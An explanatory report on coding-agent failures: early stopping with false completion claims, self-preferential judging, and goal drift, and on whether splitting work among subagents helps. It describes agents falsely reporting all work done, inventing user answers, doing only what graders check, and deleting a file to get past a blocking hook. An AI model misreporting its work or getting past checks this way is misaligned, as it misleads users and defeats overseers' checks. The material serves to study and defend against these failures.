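# Agentic laziness, self-preferential bias and goal drift in coding agents, and whether multi-agent orchestration reduces them

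## Coding agents and the three failures Anthropic named

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by repeatedly calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line, reading the results and choosing the next step. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, named three ways that coding agents can fail on long tasks. In agentic laziness, the agent stops with part of the work undone and reports that it has finished. In self-preferential bias, it approves its own output too readily. In goal drift, it loses track of what the user asked for. To reduce these failures, Anthropic recommended multi-agent orchestration, in which a program divides the work among many separate agents and collects their results. This uses more computation than a single agent does.

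### How a coding agent runs

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page of developer documentation, traces a small request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first asks to run the tests. The program around the model runs them and returns the output, which lists three failures. In its second turn, the model reads the source file and the test file. In its third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth response reports the fix and ends the loop because it contains no tool call. A larger request can chain dozens of tool calls. Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither has a limit by default.

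According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary loop stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. This rule doesn't check that the work is complete. In the auth.ts example, a test suite backs up the model's judgement. A request to review fifty possible security problems often comes with no such test, and unless somebody reads the record of the run, the agent's closing message is the only sign that it reviewed all fifty.

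Engineers call the program around the model a harness. It supplies the tools, manages the text that the model sees and controls when a run continues or ends. Claude Code is a harness, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains, and Claude is the model inside it. A developer can change an agent's behaviour by changing the harness, without changing the model. For instance, a harness can block a dangerous command before it runs or apply the developer's own check when the agent tries to finish.

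The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model can take into account at once. For a coding agent, it holds the standing instructions, tool descriptions, user requests, file contents, command output and the model's own earlier replies. It does not reset between turns, so it fills as the agent works, and one large file can add thousands of tokens. A fuller window costs more to process, and models also recall information from it less accurately. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this loss of accuracy "context rot" and attributes it partly to the transformer, the architecture behind these models, which relates every token to every other. A window of n tokens contains n² such pairs, so ten times the text means a hundred times the pairs. Training data also contains more short sequences than long ones, so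 models have less practice at connecting distant passages. Accuracy declines gradually, and less in some models than in others.

When the window nears its limit, the harness compacts the conversation by having a model summarise the older history, and the agent continues from that summary. In Claude Code, the agent also keeps the five files it used most recently. The summary preserves the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so it advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the harness resends with every request.

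A subagent is a separate run of a model, with its own context window, that another agent or a script starts to do one part of a task. Anthropic's documentation recommends subagents for side tasks that would flood the main conversation with logs or search results. A subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens, but only its summary, often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, enters the main agent's window. Most subagents start without the main conversation (the exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of it). This spares these subagents the clutter, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation reaches them only if the agent or script that assigns the task passes it on. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, also start without the CLAUDE.md file, which keeps them fast and cheap.

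### The post of June 2026

The names for the three failures come from Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a blog post of 2 June by Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, who work on Claude Code at the company. A week earlier, Anthropic had released dynamic workflows, which let Claude write a JavaScript program that starts and coordinates subagents for a particular task. In ordinary delegation, the main agent decides turn by turn what to delegate next, and every result enters its context window. In a workflow, the script holds the plan, the loop and the intermediate results, and a run can involve dozens or hundreds of agents, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. *A harness for every task* mostly gives practical advice on when to use a workflow, how to prompt for one and which patterns for dividing and checking work tend to be useful.

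Claude Code's default harness makes the model plan and execute in the same context window. Shihipar and Bidasaria consider this highly effective for many coding tasks, but say it breaks down when a task is very long, splits into many parallel parts, has a rigid structure or requires the agent to argue against its own findings. They attribute this to three failures that Claude becomes more susceptible to the longer it works on a complex task in one window: agentic laziness, self-preferential bias and goal drift.

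Anthropic defines agentic laziness as stopping partway through a complex, multi-part task and declaring it done. Its example is an agent that addresses 35 of the 50 items in a security review. The definition combines an early stop with a false report, so an agent that handled 35 items and listed the other 15 as open would not fit it. The definition covers only behaviour, although the word "laziness" suggests a motive.

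Self-preferential bias is Claude's tendency to prefer its own results or findings, especially when a user asks it to verify or judge them against a rubric, a list of marking criteria. The term covers both an agent that picks its own solution over a better one and an agent that reviews its own faulty code and passes it. The post uses debugging as an example. Good practice is to form several independent hypotheses about a fault and test each, but Shihipar and Bidasaria warn that an agent that does all of this in one context window can end up favouring its own ideas.

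In goal drift, an agent gradually strays from its original objective over many turns, especially after compaction. Each summary of the earlier context omits some details, which may include an unusual requirement or a prohibition.

Only the definition of goal drift includes a mechanism. The post says that agentic laziness and self-preferential bias get worse in longer runs, but doesn't explain why. The link to length is far from obvious for self-preferential bias, since a model can grade its own answer too generously in the second turn of a conversation.

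Researchers were using two of these terms before Anthropic did. They studied goal drift in language-model agents by giving an agent a goal in its standing instructions and then exposing it to competing objectives, and they used "self-preference" to describe a model rating its own text higher than the quality justifies. The older usage differs somewhat from Anthropic's. In the research on goal drift, the original goal typically stays in the context window throughout, whereas Shihipar and Bidasaria stress goals that get lost when a model summarises the conversation. A finding about one kind of drift may therefore not hold for the other.

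Anthropic proposes giving the work to separate subagents with "their own context windows and focused, isolated goals". It leaves most of the reasoning implicit, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If a script assigns one review item to each of fifty subagents, no single agent can skip fifteen of them unnoticed. A subagent that checks code it did not write has no earlier answer of its own to defend. A subagent with a short task may finish before its context window needs compacting.

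Shihipar and Bidasaria are inconsistent about how much a workflow achieves. They write that it generally "helps combat" the failures, but that in debugging it can "structurally prevent" self-preferential bias by having separate agents form hypotheses from different evidence, with one reading the logs, another the files and another the data. This keeps the agents from copying one another's first guess, but it does not necessarily make an agent judge its own hypothesis more severely. That is presumably why the post adds a panel of other agents to attack each hypothesis.

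### What kind of evidence the post is

The post is a vendor's guide to its own product. Anthropic knows the system from the inside and has seen it fail, which gives its description of the failures some weight, but it also earns money when customers use more tokens. The post includes examples, such as the rewriting of Bun, a large piece of software for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. It doesn't report how often any of the three failures occurs, with or without workflows, or compare a workflow with a single agent on the same task. It also gives no figure for the extra cost, although Anthropic warns more than once that workflows can use significantly more tokens and says that most traditional coding tasks do not need five reviewers.

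In *Ingest*, a set of notes in a personal knowledge base, zby objects that Anthropic's post contains no measurement or baseline and shows only uses that worked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Explains How Claude Builds Its Own Execution Harnesses* reports mixed reactions among developers and quotes one who called the feature "a very cool way to set tokens on fire". Neither is strong evidence against workflows, because the notes are one reader's opinion and the quotation comes from a Reddit thread. However, anyone can check that the post has no baseline.

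Sources disagree on the only figure in the definitions. The post on Anthropic's website gives it as 35 of 50 review items, while retellings by nibzard, a developer who builds a similar system for web browsers, and by movez, in *Master Dynamic Workflows in Claude Code*, give it as 20 of 50. The post also appeared on X, and it is unclear where the lower number originated. The discrepancy matters little, because Shihipar and Bidasaria use the figure to illustrate agentic laziness and do not present it as a measured result, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a completion rate of 70 or 40 per cent.

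### The length claim and the separation claim

The post makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that the three failures grow more likely the longer a model works in a single context. The second is that dividing the work among subagents with their own contexts reduces them. Even if long contexts cause the failures, dividing the work might not help, for example because agents lose information when they hand work to one another. Dividing the work might also help for a reason unrelated to context length. zby suggests a simpler explanation, that a workflow uses more computation in total and gives each part of the task a fresh share of the model's attention. The point about attention nearly restates the first claim. The point about computation is an alternative explanation, because if it is right, a single agent with the same token budget might do just as well.

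The two claims therefore need different experiments. To test the length claim, a researcher would keep the model and task fixed and vary how much text is already in the context window. To test the separation claim, the researcher would compare several agents with one agent that may use as much compute as all of them combined.

Anthropic's earlier engineering posts complicate the length claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it approached the limit of its context window, a behaviour sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic found that compaction did not fix this well enough, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. A reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty window and a written handover, did work. This seems to support both claims, but the premature endings disappeared when engineers put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same harness, and Anthropic's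 *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". This kind of early stopping therefore depended on the model and how close it was to the limit, not just on the length of the run. Shihipar and Bidasaria still list early stopping as a problem in a post that refers to the later Claude Opus 4.8, so it probably has more than one cause.

Length does not seem to explain another case. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* discusses projects too large for one context window, which a series of agent sessions works on in turn. Late in such a project, a new session would sometimes see that earlier sessions had built some of the features and declare the whole job done. When it made this mistake, it had only just begun to fill its context window. A subagent in a workflow often starts in the same position, with a clean context and a codebase that other agents have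 partly changed.

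## Stopping early and reporting the work as done

An agent that handles 35 of 50 items may be unable to do the other 15, may have hit a cap on turns or spending, or may have stopped when it could have continued. In each case, the agent can say in its closing message that items are missing, or it can present the work as complete. Anthropic's definition of agentic laziness doesn't distinguish between these reasons for stopping, but the remedy depends on which one applies. A larger budget helps an agent that hit a cap, but not one that can't do the work or one that stopped with budget to spare.

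The harness's log shows whether a cap ended the run. It is harder to tell whether the agent was unable to finish or stopped unnecessarily, and the simplest test is to ask it to carry on. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this repeatedly while running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks. In his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he writes that when he asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

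Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, and did not acknowledge its failure to convert the program until Greenblatt asked directly. When he then told it to remove the old versions, it again did only part of the job and did not mention the rest. He considers the case a mixture of limited ability and bad behaviour.

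An agent's explanation for stopping is weaker evidence. Greenblatt's agents sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. When he challenged one of these excuses, the agent agreed that it had been looking for a reason to stop, but he doubts that a model has enough insight into itself for that admission to mean much.

### Coverage and the reporting gap

Two numbers separate how much an agent did from how much it claimed. If a user requests n items, the agent completes d of them and its report claims c, then

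coverage = d / n

reporting gap = (c − d) / n

The 35-of-50 example and the most widely reported real case work out as follows.

| Case | Requested | Done | Claimed | Coverage | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security review, reported as complete | 50 | 35 | 50 | 70% | 30% |
| Same review, with 15 items listed as open | 50 | 35 | 35 | 70% | 0% |
| The 80 files | 80 | at most 11 | 80 | at most 13.75% | at least 86.25% |

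Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the 80-file case to Fortune. According to *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), a user told Claude Code to go through each of 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code supplied a full report and said all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. An agent can open a file without reviewing it properly, so 11 is an upper limit on the files done. The anecdote reached the press second-hand, without a transcript. It shows that an agent can report far more work than it did, but not how often this happens.

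When an agent claims to have finished everything, the reporting gap is one minus the coverage. The gap is smaller when the agent admits what is missing, and a user who knows which 15 items remain open can assign them again. Measuring coverage requires a list of items. When Anthropic gave a coding agent only a short description of an application, the result had fewer features than when another agent first expanded the description into a specification. Coverage could not be calculated in the first case because nobody had listed the features in advance. Coverage also counts all items equally, but Greenblatt found that agents mostly skipped the harder parts, so a coverage of 70 per cent may represent much less than 70 per cent of the effort.

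### How often agents oversell their work

The largest study of false reports in ordinary use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems. It examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from Transluce's own staff and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* reports that the collection records developers working with agents on their own repositories, with one system answering each prompt. Different models therefore received different tasks, and Zhang warns against using the results to rank them.

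Zhang calls this behaviour "overselling". An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports, even though the agent had access to the accurate information, for example in the output of a command it had run. Examples include reporting that a web page works when the agent could not see it, leaving a failed command out of a summary and ticking off a test that was never run. A claim does not count as overselling if the agent names the specific gap in the same message. Because the definition concerns reporting rather than the amount of work done, an agent that did a tenth of the job and admitted it would not be overselling.

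A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the transcripts. It had to collect the agent's claims, look for the evidence behind each and decide whether a user would be misled. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The team had tested the judging instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked the severe verdicts by hand and used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue against them.

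In one of the published examples of overselling, an agent had to update a set of integration tests and deleted one that it could not convert. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning, but its summary to the user read "Integration Tests Converted ✅" and listed 16 converted tests in the affected file. In a worked example from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented an answer each time and saved the results as the user's decisions.

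The judge found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) and 0.1 per cent of 3,627 Transluce sessions (a handful). Zhang's headline figure of around 2 per cent therefore describes SWE-chat, the public collection. The rate across both collections is about 1 per cent.

This figure differs from the rate of early stopping because it leaves out milder overselling and includes false claims by agents that did all the work. Zhang chose not to measure laziness, because proving that an agent neglected something requires checking the whole transcript for a missing action. The figure is also a share of all sessions, including those where the user wants one small edit and the agent has little to skip, so the rate could be considerably higher on long, multi-part tasks. But a judge that wrongly flagged one session in a hundred would produce more than half of the severe cases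 in SWE-chat, so the estimate depends heavily on the team's work to remove false alarms.

Nolan writes that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex coding agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a request to modify code that did not exist. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* traces the term "agentic laziness" to Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which predates the post of June 2026. The card's definition is broader than the post's because it includes incomplete answers and cutting corners even when the agent does not declare the work done.

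### The audit of nearly 7,000 sessions

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of Claude Code on GitHub. It covered 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). The developer benvanik (2026) posted a full report with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which Claude wrote from the logs. The sessions ran from 30 January to 1 April and came from four systems-programming projects.

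The number most relevant to early stopping comes from a stop hook, a script that the harness runs when the agent tries to end its turn. The hook searched the agent's message for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?". If it found a match, it blocked the stop and told the agent to continue. It fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March, which the report contrasts with zero before 8 March. This contrast is weak because the developers added each phrase after a particular incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the hook did not yet exist.

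The breakdown also contains fewer clear cases of early stopping than the total suggests. Only 18 firings carry the label "premature stopping". Another 73 were for phrases such as "existing issue", which an agent can use to avoid responsibility for a failure but which may also be true. In 40 cases the agent stopped early to ask for permission to continue, but did not falsely report the work as done. The last two categories, problems labelled as known limitations and excuses about session length, account for 18 more. The categories add up to 149, and the report does not explain the other 24.

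The counts of tool calls are more reliable because they do not depend on the agent's choice of words. Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, and 2.0 from 8 March. The share of edits to files that it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent. The agent was investigating less before it acted, which resembles the 80-file case, but these figures do not measure how many tasks it left unfinished. The developers had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five, ten or more across ten projects in early March. Different tasks and less supervision could account for part of the decline.

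The report blames a reduction in the model's "thinking", the reasoning text that it generates before it acts. It bases this partly on the date when Claude Code began hiding that text. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the hiding affected only the display and left the reasoning unchanged. Anthropic later confirmed that the product had got worse, for other reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

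- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. On every later turn, the program deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent carried on without a record of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
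- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Most of this happened too late to explain the stop-hook figures. The hook's 173 firings ended on 25 March, the day before the bug appeared, and the audit's data ended two weeks before the word limits. The word limits therefore cannot have caused what Laurenzo measured, although Nolan's article links the audit to Anthropic's attempt to make the model more concise. Only the lower effort setting fits the dates, and it cannot explain everything, because by late February, according to the audit, the estimated amount of reasoning had already fallen by 67 per cent and the number of files read per edit had more than halved. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the new model may have contributed.

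Anthropic's own tests initially failed to reproduce the problems. InfoQ attributes this partly to staff using different builds from customers and partly to evaluations too narrow to catch the effect of the word limits. A laboratory's good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that its agent finishes long jobs.

### Why agents stop early

Greenblatt considers training the most likely cause. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only part of a task, skipping the rest doesn't lower the score, and with a penalty on length, skipping it raises the score. Suppose the grader checks an item with probability p and gives a reward r if it finds the item done, while the length penalty for doing the item is c. Doing the item changes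 the expected reward by pr − c, so training favours skipping it whenever pr is less than c. With r = 1 and c = 0.2, doing an item raises the expected reward by 0.8 if the grader always checks it, but lowers it by 0.1 if the grader checks it one time in ten. If the grader also relies on the agent's summary, an agent that skips the item and claims to have done it may still get the reward.

This simple model predicts that agents will skip items that are long or hard to check, which is roughly what Greenblatt saw. His agents tended to leave out the trickier parts and those where nobody could immediately tell whether the work was complete. The model also explains why the false report and the early stop so often occur together. But Greenblatt presents the training explanation as a guess, and outsiders cannot inspect the graders Anthropic used.

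Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, reports that the agents sometimes reasoned privately about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests of their own and ended the task once those passed. They did not tamper with the grader, but did only the work they expected it to check. Fu compares this to Google DeepMind's MONA experiment, in which an agent had to write tests first and then code to pass them. The agent learned to test only that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and then wrote a function that always returns an empty list. This is good evidence that training can produce the behaviour. It is not yet known whether training is the main cause in commercial agents, and Fu calls the reason for early stopping "still unclear".

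Pressure to be concise is another proposed cause. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders once favoured long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers cost more, so developers began to push models to be brief, and he thinks too much of this pressure makes models do less than users asked. The best evidence is the word limit of April 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Code's instructions by removing lines one at a time, and one evaluation linked the limit to a 3 per cent drop in general coding quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. However, the agents may have made more mistakes without stopping any sooner.

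In the same article, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argued that developers train models to solve problems without using too much compute. The lower effort setting shows that a company will accept slightly worse results to save time and tokens. Replying to another user's complaint, bcherny described five transcripts in which Claude Code let the model decide how much to reason on each turn. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are a small sample, and they show invented facts rather than unfinished work, but they do suggest that too little reasoning can lead to false statements without any intention to mislead.

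### Context anxiety and the length of a run

The best evidence on the context window comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that "context anxiety" could set in while Sonnet 4.5 still had plenty of room in its window. The model's estimates of how many tokens it had left were precise but consistently too low.

Cognition's engineers found a fix that also serves as a rough experiment. They enabled a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. It could use no more text than before and only the apparent limit had changed, so the early stopping must have depended largely on the model's estimate of how close the limit was, not on a long context alone. Cognition gives no counts, but the result is hard to explain in any other way.

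Anthropic reported that this behaviour disappeared from its own harness with Opus 4.5. Greenblatt partly disagrees. He often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before its 200,000-token window ran out, and suspects that it had learned to avoid compaction. A training harness that handled compaction badly, or not at all, would have penalised any run that reached the limit. Both accounts may be accurate, since he gave his agents vaguer tasks and used different harnesses.

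Greenblatt saw milder early stopping in Opus 4.6, which has a window of one million tokens. It tended to begin at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, which is 50 to 70 per cent of that window and more than twice Opus 4.5's entire window. Opus 4.5 usually stopped close to its limit. So Claude models don't begin to stop early at a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the window. However, these are one user's impressions, and his tasks changed at about the time he switched models.

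There is a further difficulty in showing that early stopping grows with length. An agent can end the task at any turn, and each turn is another opportunity to do so wrongly. Suppose the chance of a premature stop is 1 per cent per turn and never changes. The chance that the agent has stopped prematurely within t turns is

1 − 0.99^t

which is about 39 per cent after 50 turns and 63 per cent after 100. Longer tasks would fail more often even if a full context window had no effect on the model. To support Anthropic's claim that models become more susceptible over time, the chance per turn would have to rise. Greenblatt's observation that the trouble starts late in a run points that way, but agents may also leave the hardest items until last. Varying only the amount of text already in the window, as a test of the length claim requires, would separate these explanations.

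The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's, that some models stop early as they approach their own estimate of their limit. A general effect of length is plausible but unproven, and it would not explain why agents in fresh sessions declared a half-built project finished.

### Getting a single agent to finish

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be thorough, but this is not very reliable. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt before Sonnet 4.5 stopped wrapping up too early. Greenblatt wrote instructions telling the model to overcome its bias towards stopping, but the model often did not follow them.

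He had more success with an exit checklist that made the agent check whether it had followed the instructions. The checklist helped more when the agent also had to start a separate reviewer. The agent still skipped steps, so he added a stop hook that let it exit only after it had output a set sentence saying it had completed the task and the checklist. The agent sometimes output the sentence when it was false. It also fixed some problems partway through the checklist and then skipped the remaining steps, until he made it restart from the top after every fix. When he gave it a budget, it used the budget as an excuse to stop.

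Greenblatt says his final arrangement mostly solved the problem for Opus 4.5, but it made the work slower and the results bloated. With Opus 4.6, the most thorough version of the checklist did more harm than good, because the agent spent too long on unproductive checks. He now uses a shorter one and has another agent look for missing work.

Both his hook and the one in Laurenzo's audit inspect what the agent writes, so an agent can get past them by writing something else. A completion gate that inspects the work is harder to pass without doing it. For 80 files, a script could keep the list outside the context window, compare it with the log of files opened and block the run from ending while any remain. This would have caught the case that Russell described, although it could not check whether the agent had reviewed each file properly. For code, the gate can run a test suite. The agent must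 not be able to alter the gate, since Zhang also found agents weakening such checks without permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions, and in one session a hook blocked an agent, which then deleted the file that had triggered the hook.

Other developers restart the agent whenever it stops. One version, known as the "Ralph Wiggum" method, uses a script or hook to keep the agent in a continuous loop. Fu says that a crude forced loop reduces early stopping a lot, as does training on better examples, but gives no figures.

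*PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) measured the effect of making agents continue. Agents tried to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, and most models often quit early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. A second harness, IterativeAgent, removed the option of ending early and prompted the model to work one step at a time. With this harness, the average score of OpenAI's o1 rose from about 13 to 24 per cent, but that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not tended to quit early, fell from about 21 to 16 per cent. The models are old and the two harnesses also used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that forcing an agent to continue helps mainly when stopping early was the problem.

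A gate can also do harm when the agent cannot do the remaining work. If the agent can stop only by declaring every item complete, then on an impossible item it must either run until its budget is gone or make a false claim. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks in Anthropic's tests, even under clear instructions not to. A better gate would let the agent mark an individual item as "blocked", require a reason and pass the item to a person. Coverage would stay below 100 per cent, but the user would know which items were missing.

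## Judging one's own work too kindly

Nobody can write a complete automatic test for the thoroughness of a security review or the clarity of a design, so a completion gate for such work often relies on a model's verdict instead of a test suite. The easiest model to ask is the one that has just done the work, and Greenblatt's exit checklist relied on this kind of self-assessment. Anthropic's term self-preferential bias covers several ways such a verdict can be too favourable, three of which researchers have measured.

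| Effect | What researchers compare | What counts as the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A model's own output and somebody else's | The model scores its own higher than the quality justifies |
| Self-attribution bias | One output, shown as the model's own earlier turn or in a user's message | The model rates it more favourably as its own turn |
| Self-correction blind spot | One error, placed in the model's reply or in a user's message | The model corrects the error only in the user's message |

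A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, labelled "user" for messages to the model and "assistant" for the model's own replies. Self-attribution bias and the blind spot depend on these labels, but self-preference can occur even when nothing in the conversation indicates who wrote the text.

### Self-preference and familiar text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study of the cause, examined whether models favour their own text because they can identify it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person, and chose the better one. A separate prompt asked which of the two it had written. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the models often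 chose a summary for its position. Llama 2 reversed its choice after the swap in 89 per cent of cases, and even GPT-4 did so in 25 per cent.

For any two of the models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100 per cent. If one model picks its own summary 70 per cent of the time and the other picks its own 60 per cent, at least one is overrating itself. GPT-4 also told its own summaries from the rest with 73.5 per cent accuracy.

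Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on the recognition task. After 500 examples, both identified their own summaries more than 90 per cent of the time, and the better a model was at this, the more strongly it preferred its own work. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. On the other, the labels made no clear difference, and Llama 2 showed no clear response to them on either collection. The study therefore suggests, but does not prove, that recognition causes self-preference, as the researchers acknowledge.

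A simpler explanation does without recognition. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model: the higher the probability that the model assigns to each successive token, the lower the perplexity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour any text with low perplexity, including their own. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had voted for the better of two answers, and defined a judge's bias as

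bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer, and 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the rival's. The difference, 0.52, is its bias score, the highest of the eight models. Three of the others had negative scores, meaning that they underrated their own answers.

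The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons. If a judge leans towards the kind of answer that usually wins whenever a case is close, most of its mistakes will favour the stronger model, whether or not that model is the judge.

Most of the models that Wataoka and colleagues could test scored low-perplexity answers higher than people did, by about the same amount whether or not the model had written the answer. This suggests that models favor their own answers because they find them more predictable. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so they tested this explanation mainly on small open models from 2023. If the explanation is right, hiding the author's name from a judge won't remove self-preference, because the judge is responding to the text itself.

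### When the preference is justified

A model that prefers its own output is not biased if that output is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that outperforms a much weaker rival on every task. The stronger model should choose its own answer every time, yet a simple count of its choices would make it look biased. To measure bias, researchers need an independent measure of quality.

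Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people rated each answer, and the models then rated the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the same family)

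Here γ is the self-preference that remains after accounting for quality, and λ is the corresponding bonus for related models, such as an older Claude model judged by a newer one. With β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and a = 0, an answer that people rate at 0.5 would receive 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was comparable to a 0.02 difference on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00. A bias of that size can change the ranking of two nearly equal models, but it is unlikely to make a judge pass plainly broken code. The tasks were question answering and summarisation,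 so the estimate may not apply to code.

Code has the advantage that a test can settle which answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave 11 judge models mathematics problems, factual questions and short programming tasks, and had each judge compare its own answers with those of seven other models. They looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct and calculated two figures:

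- the legitimate share: of the verdicts in which the judge chose its own answer, the proportion in which that answer was correct
- the harmful rate: of the cases in which only the other answer was correct, the proportion in which the judge still chose its own

The legitimate share and the harmful rate can both be high. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 80 of 100 such cases, and the judge chooses it in 78 of those 80. In the other 20, it wrongly chooses its own answer 14 times. The legitimate share is then 78 out of 92, or 85 per cent, while the harmful rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. A strong model is usually right when it prefers its own work, but its judgement gives little protection when that work is wrong.

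For the largest Llama and Qwen models, the legitimate share was about 95 to 97 per cent in mathematics and 81 to 89 per cent on the programming tasks and factual questions. Yet Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 86 per cent in mathematics and 73 per cent on factual questions, and large models had harmful rates of roughly 50 to 75 per cent on the programming tasks.

Favouritism probably does not explain the whole harmful rate. A model that misread the problem when writing its program may misread it again when judging, and would then choose the wrong program even if another model had written it. Chen and colleagues also found that models which wrote correct programs more often were better at judging programs, with a correlation of 0.90. Misunderstanding and bias do the same harm to anyone relying on the verdict, but hiding who wrote each program could remove only the bias.

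The harmful rate was highest when judges had to answer immediately, lower when they first wrote out their reasoning step by step, and lowest for models trained to produce long reasoning. This makes sense if many of the wrong verdicts come from misunderstandings, because a judge that works through the problem again may find its mistake.

The programs in that study were short. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language-model judges for software engineering, also tests whether judges favour candidates from their own model family, because a similar coding style could sway the verdict. Two of its three judges, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, are far smaller than the models that run commercial coding agents.

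### The same patch as the model's own turn

An agent that reviews its own pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) usually has nothing to compare it with. It has just written the change, which is still in the conversation when the harness prompts it to judge whether the change is correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the paper appeared in March 2026, three months before the company's post on workflows.

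They used three prompt formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes a patch and rates it within a single response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline, which serves as the fresh context, a new conversation begins with a user's message that contains the patch and describes it only as a proposed change. The model gives a score from 0 to 10, and the shift for patch i is

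Δ(i) = r_self(i) − r_base(i)

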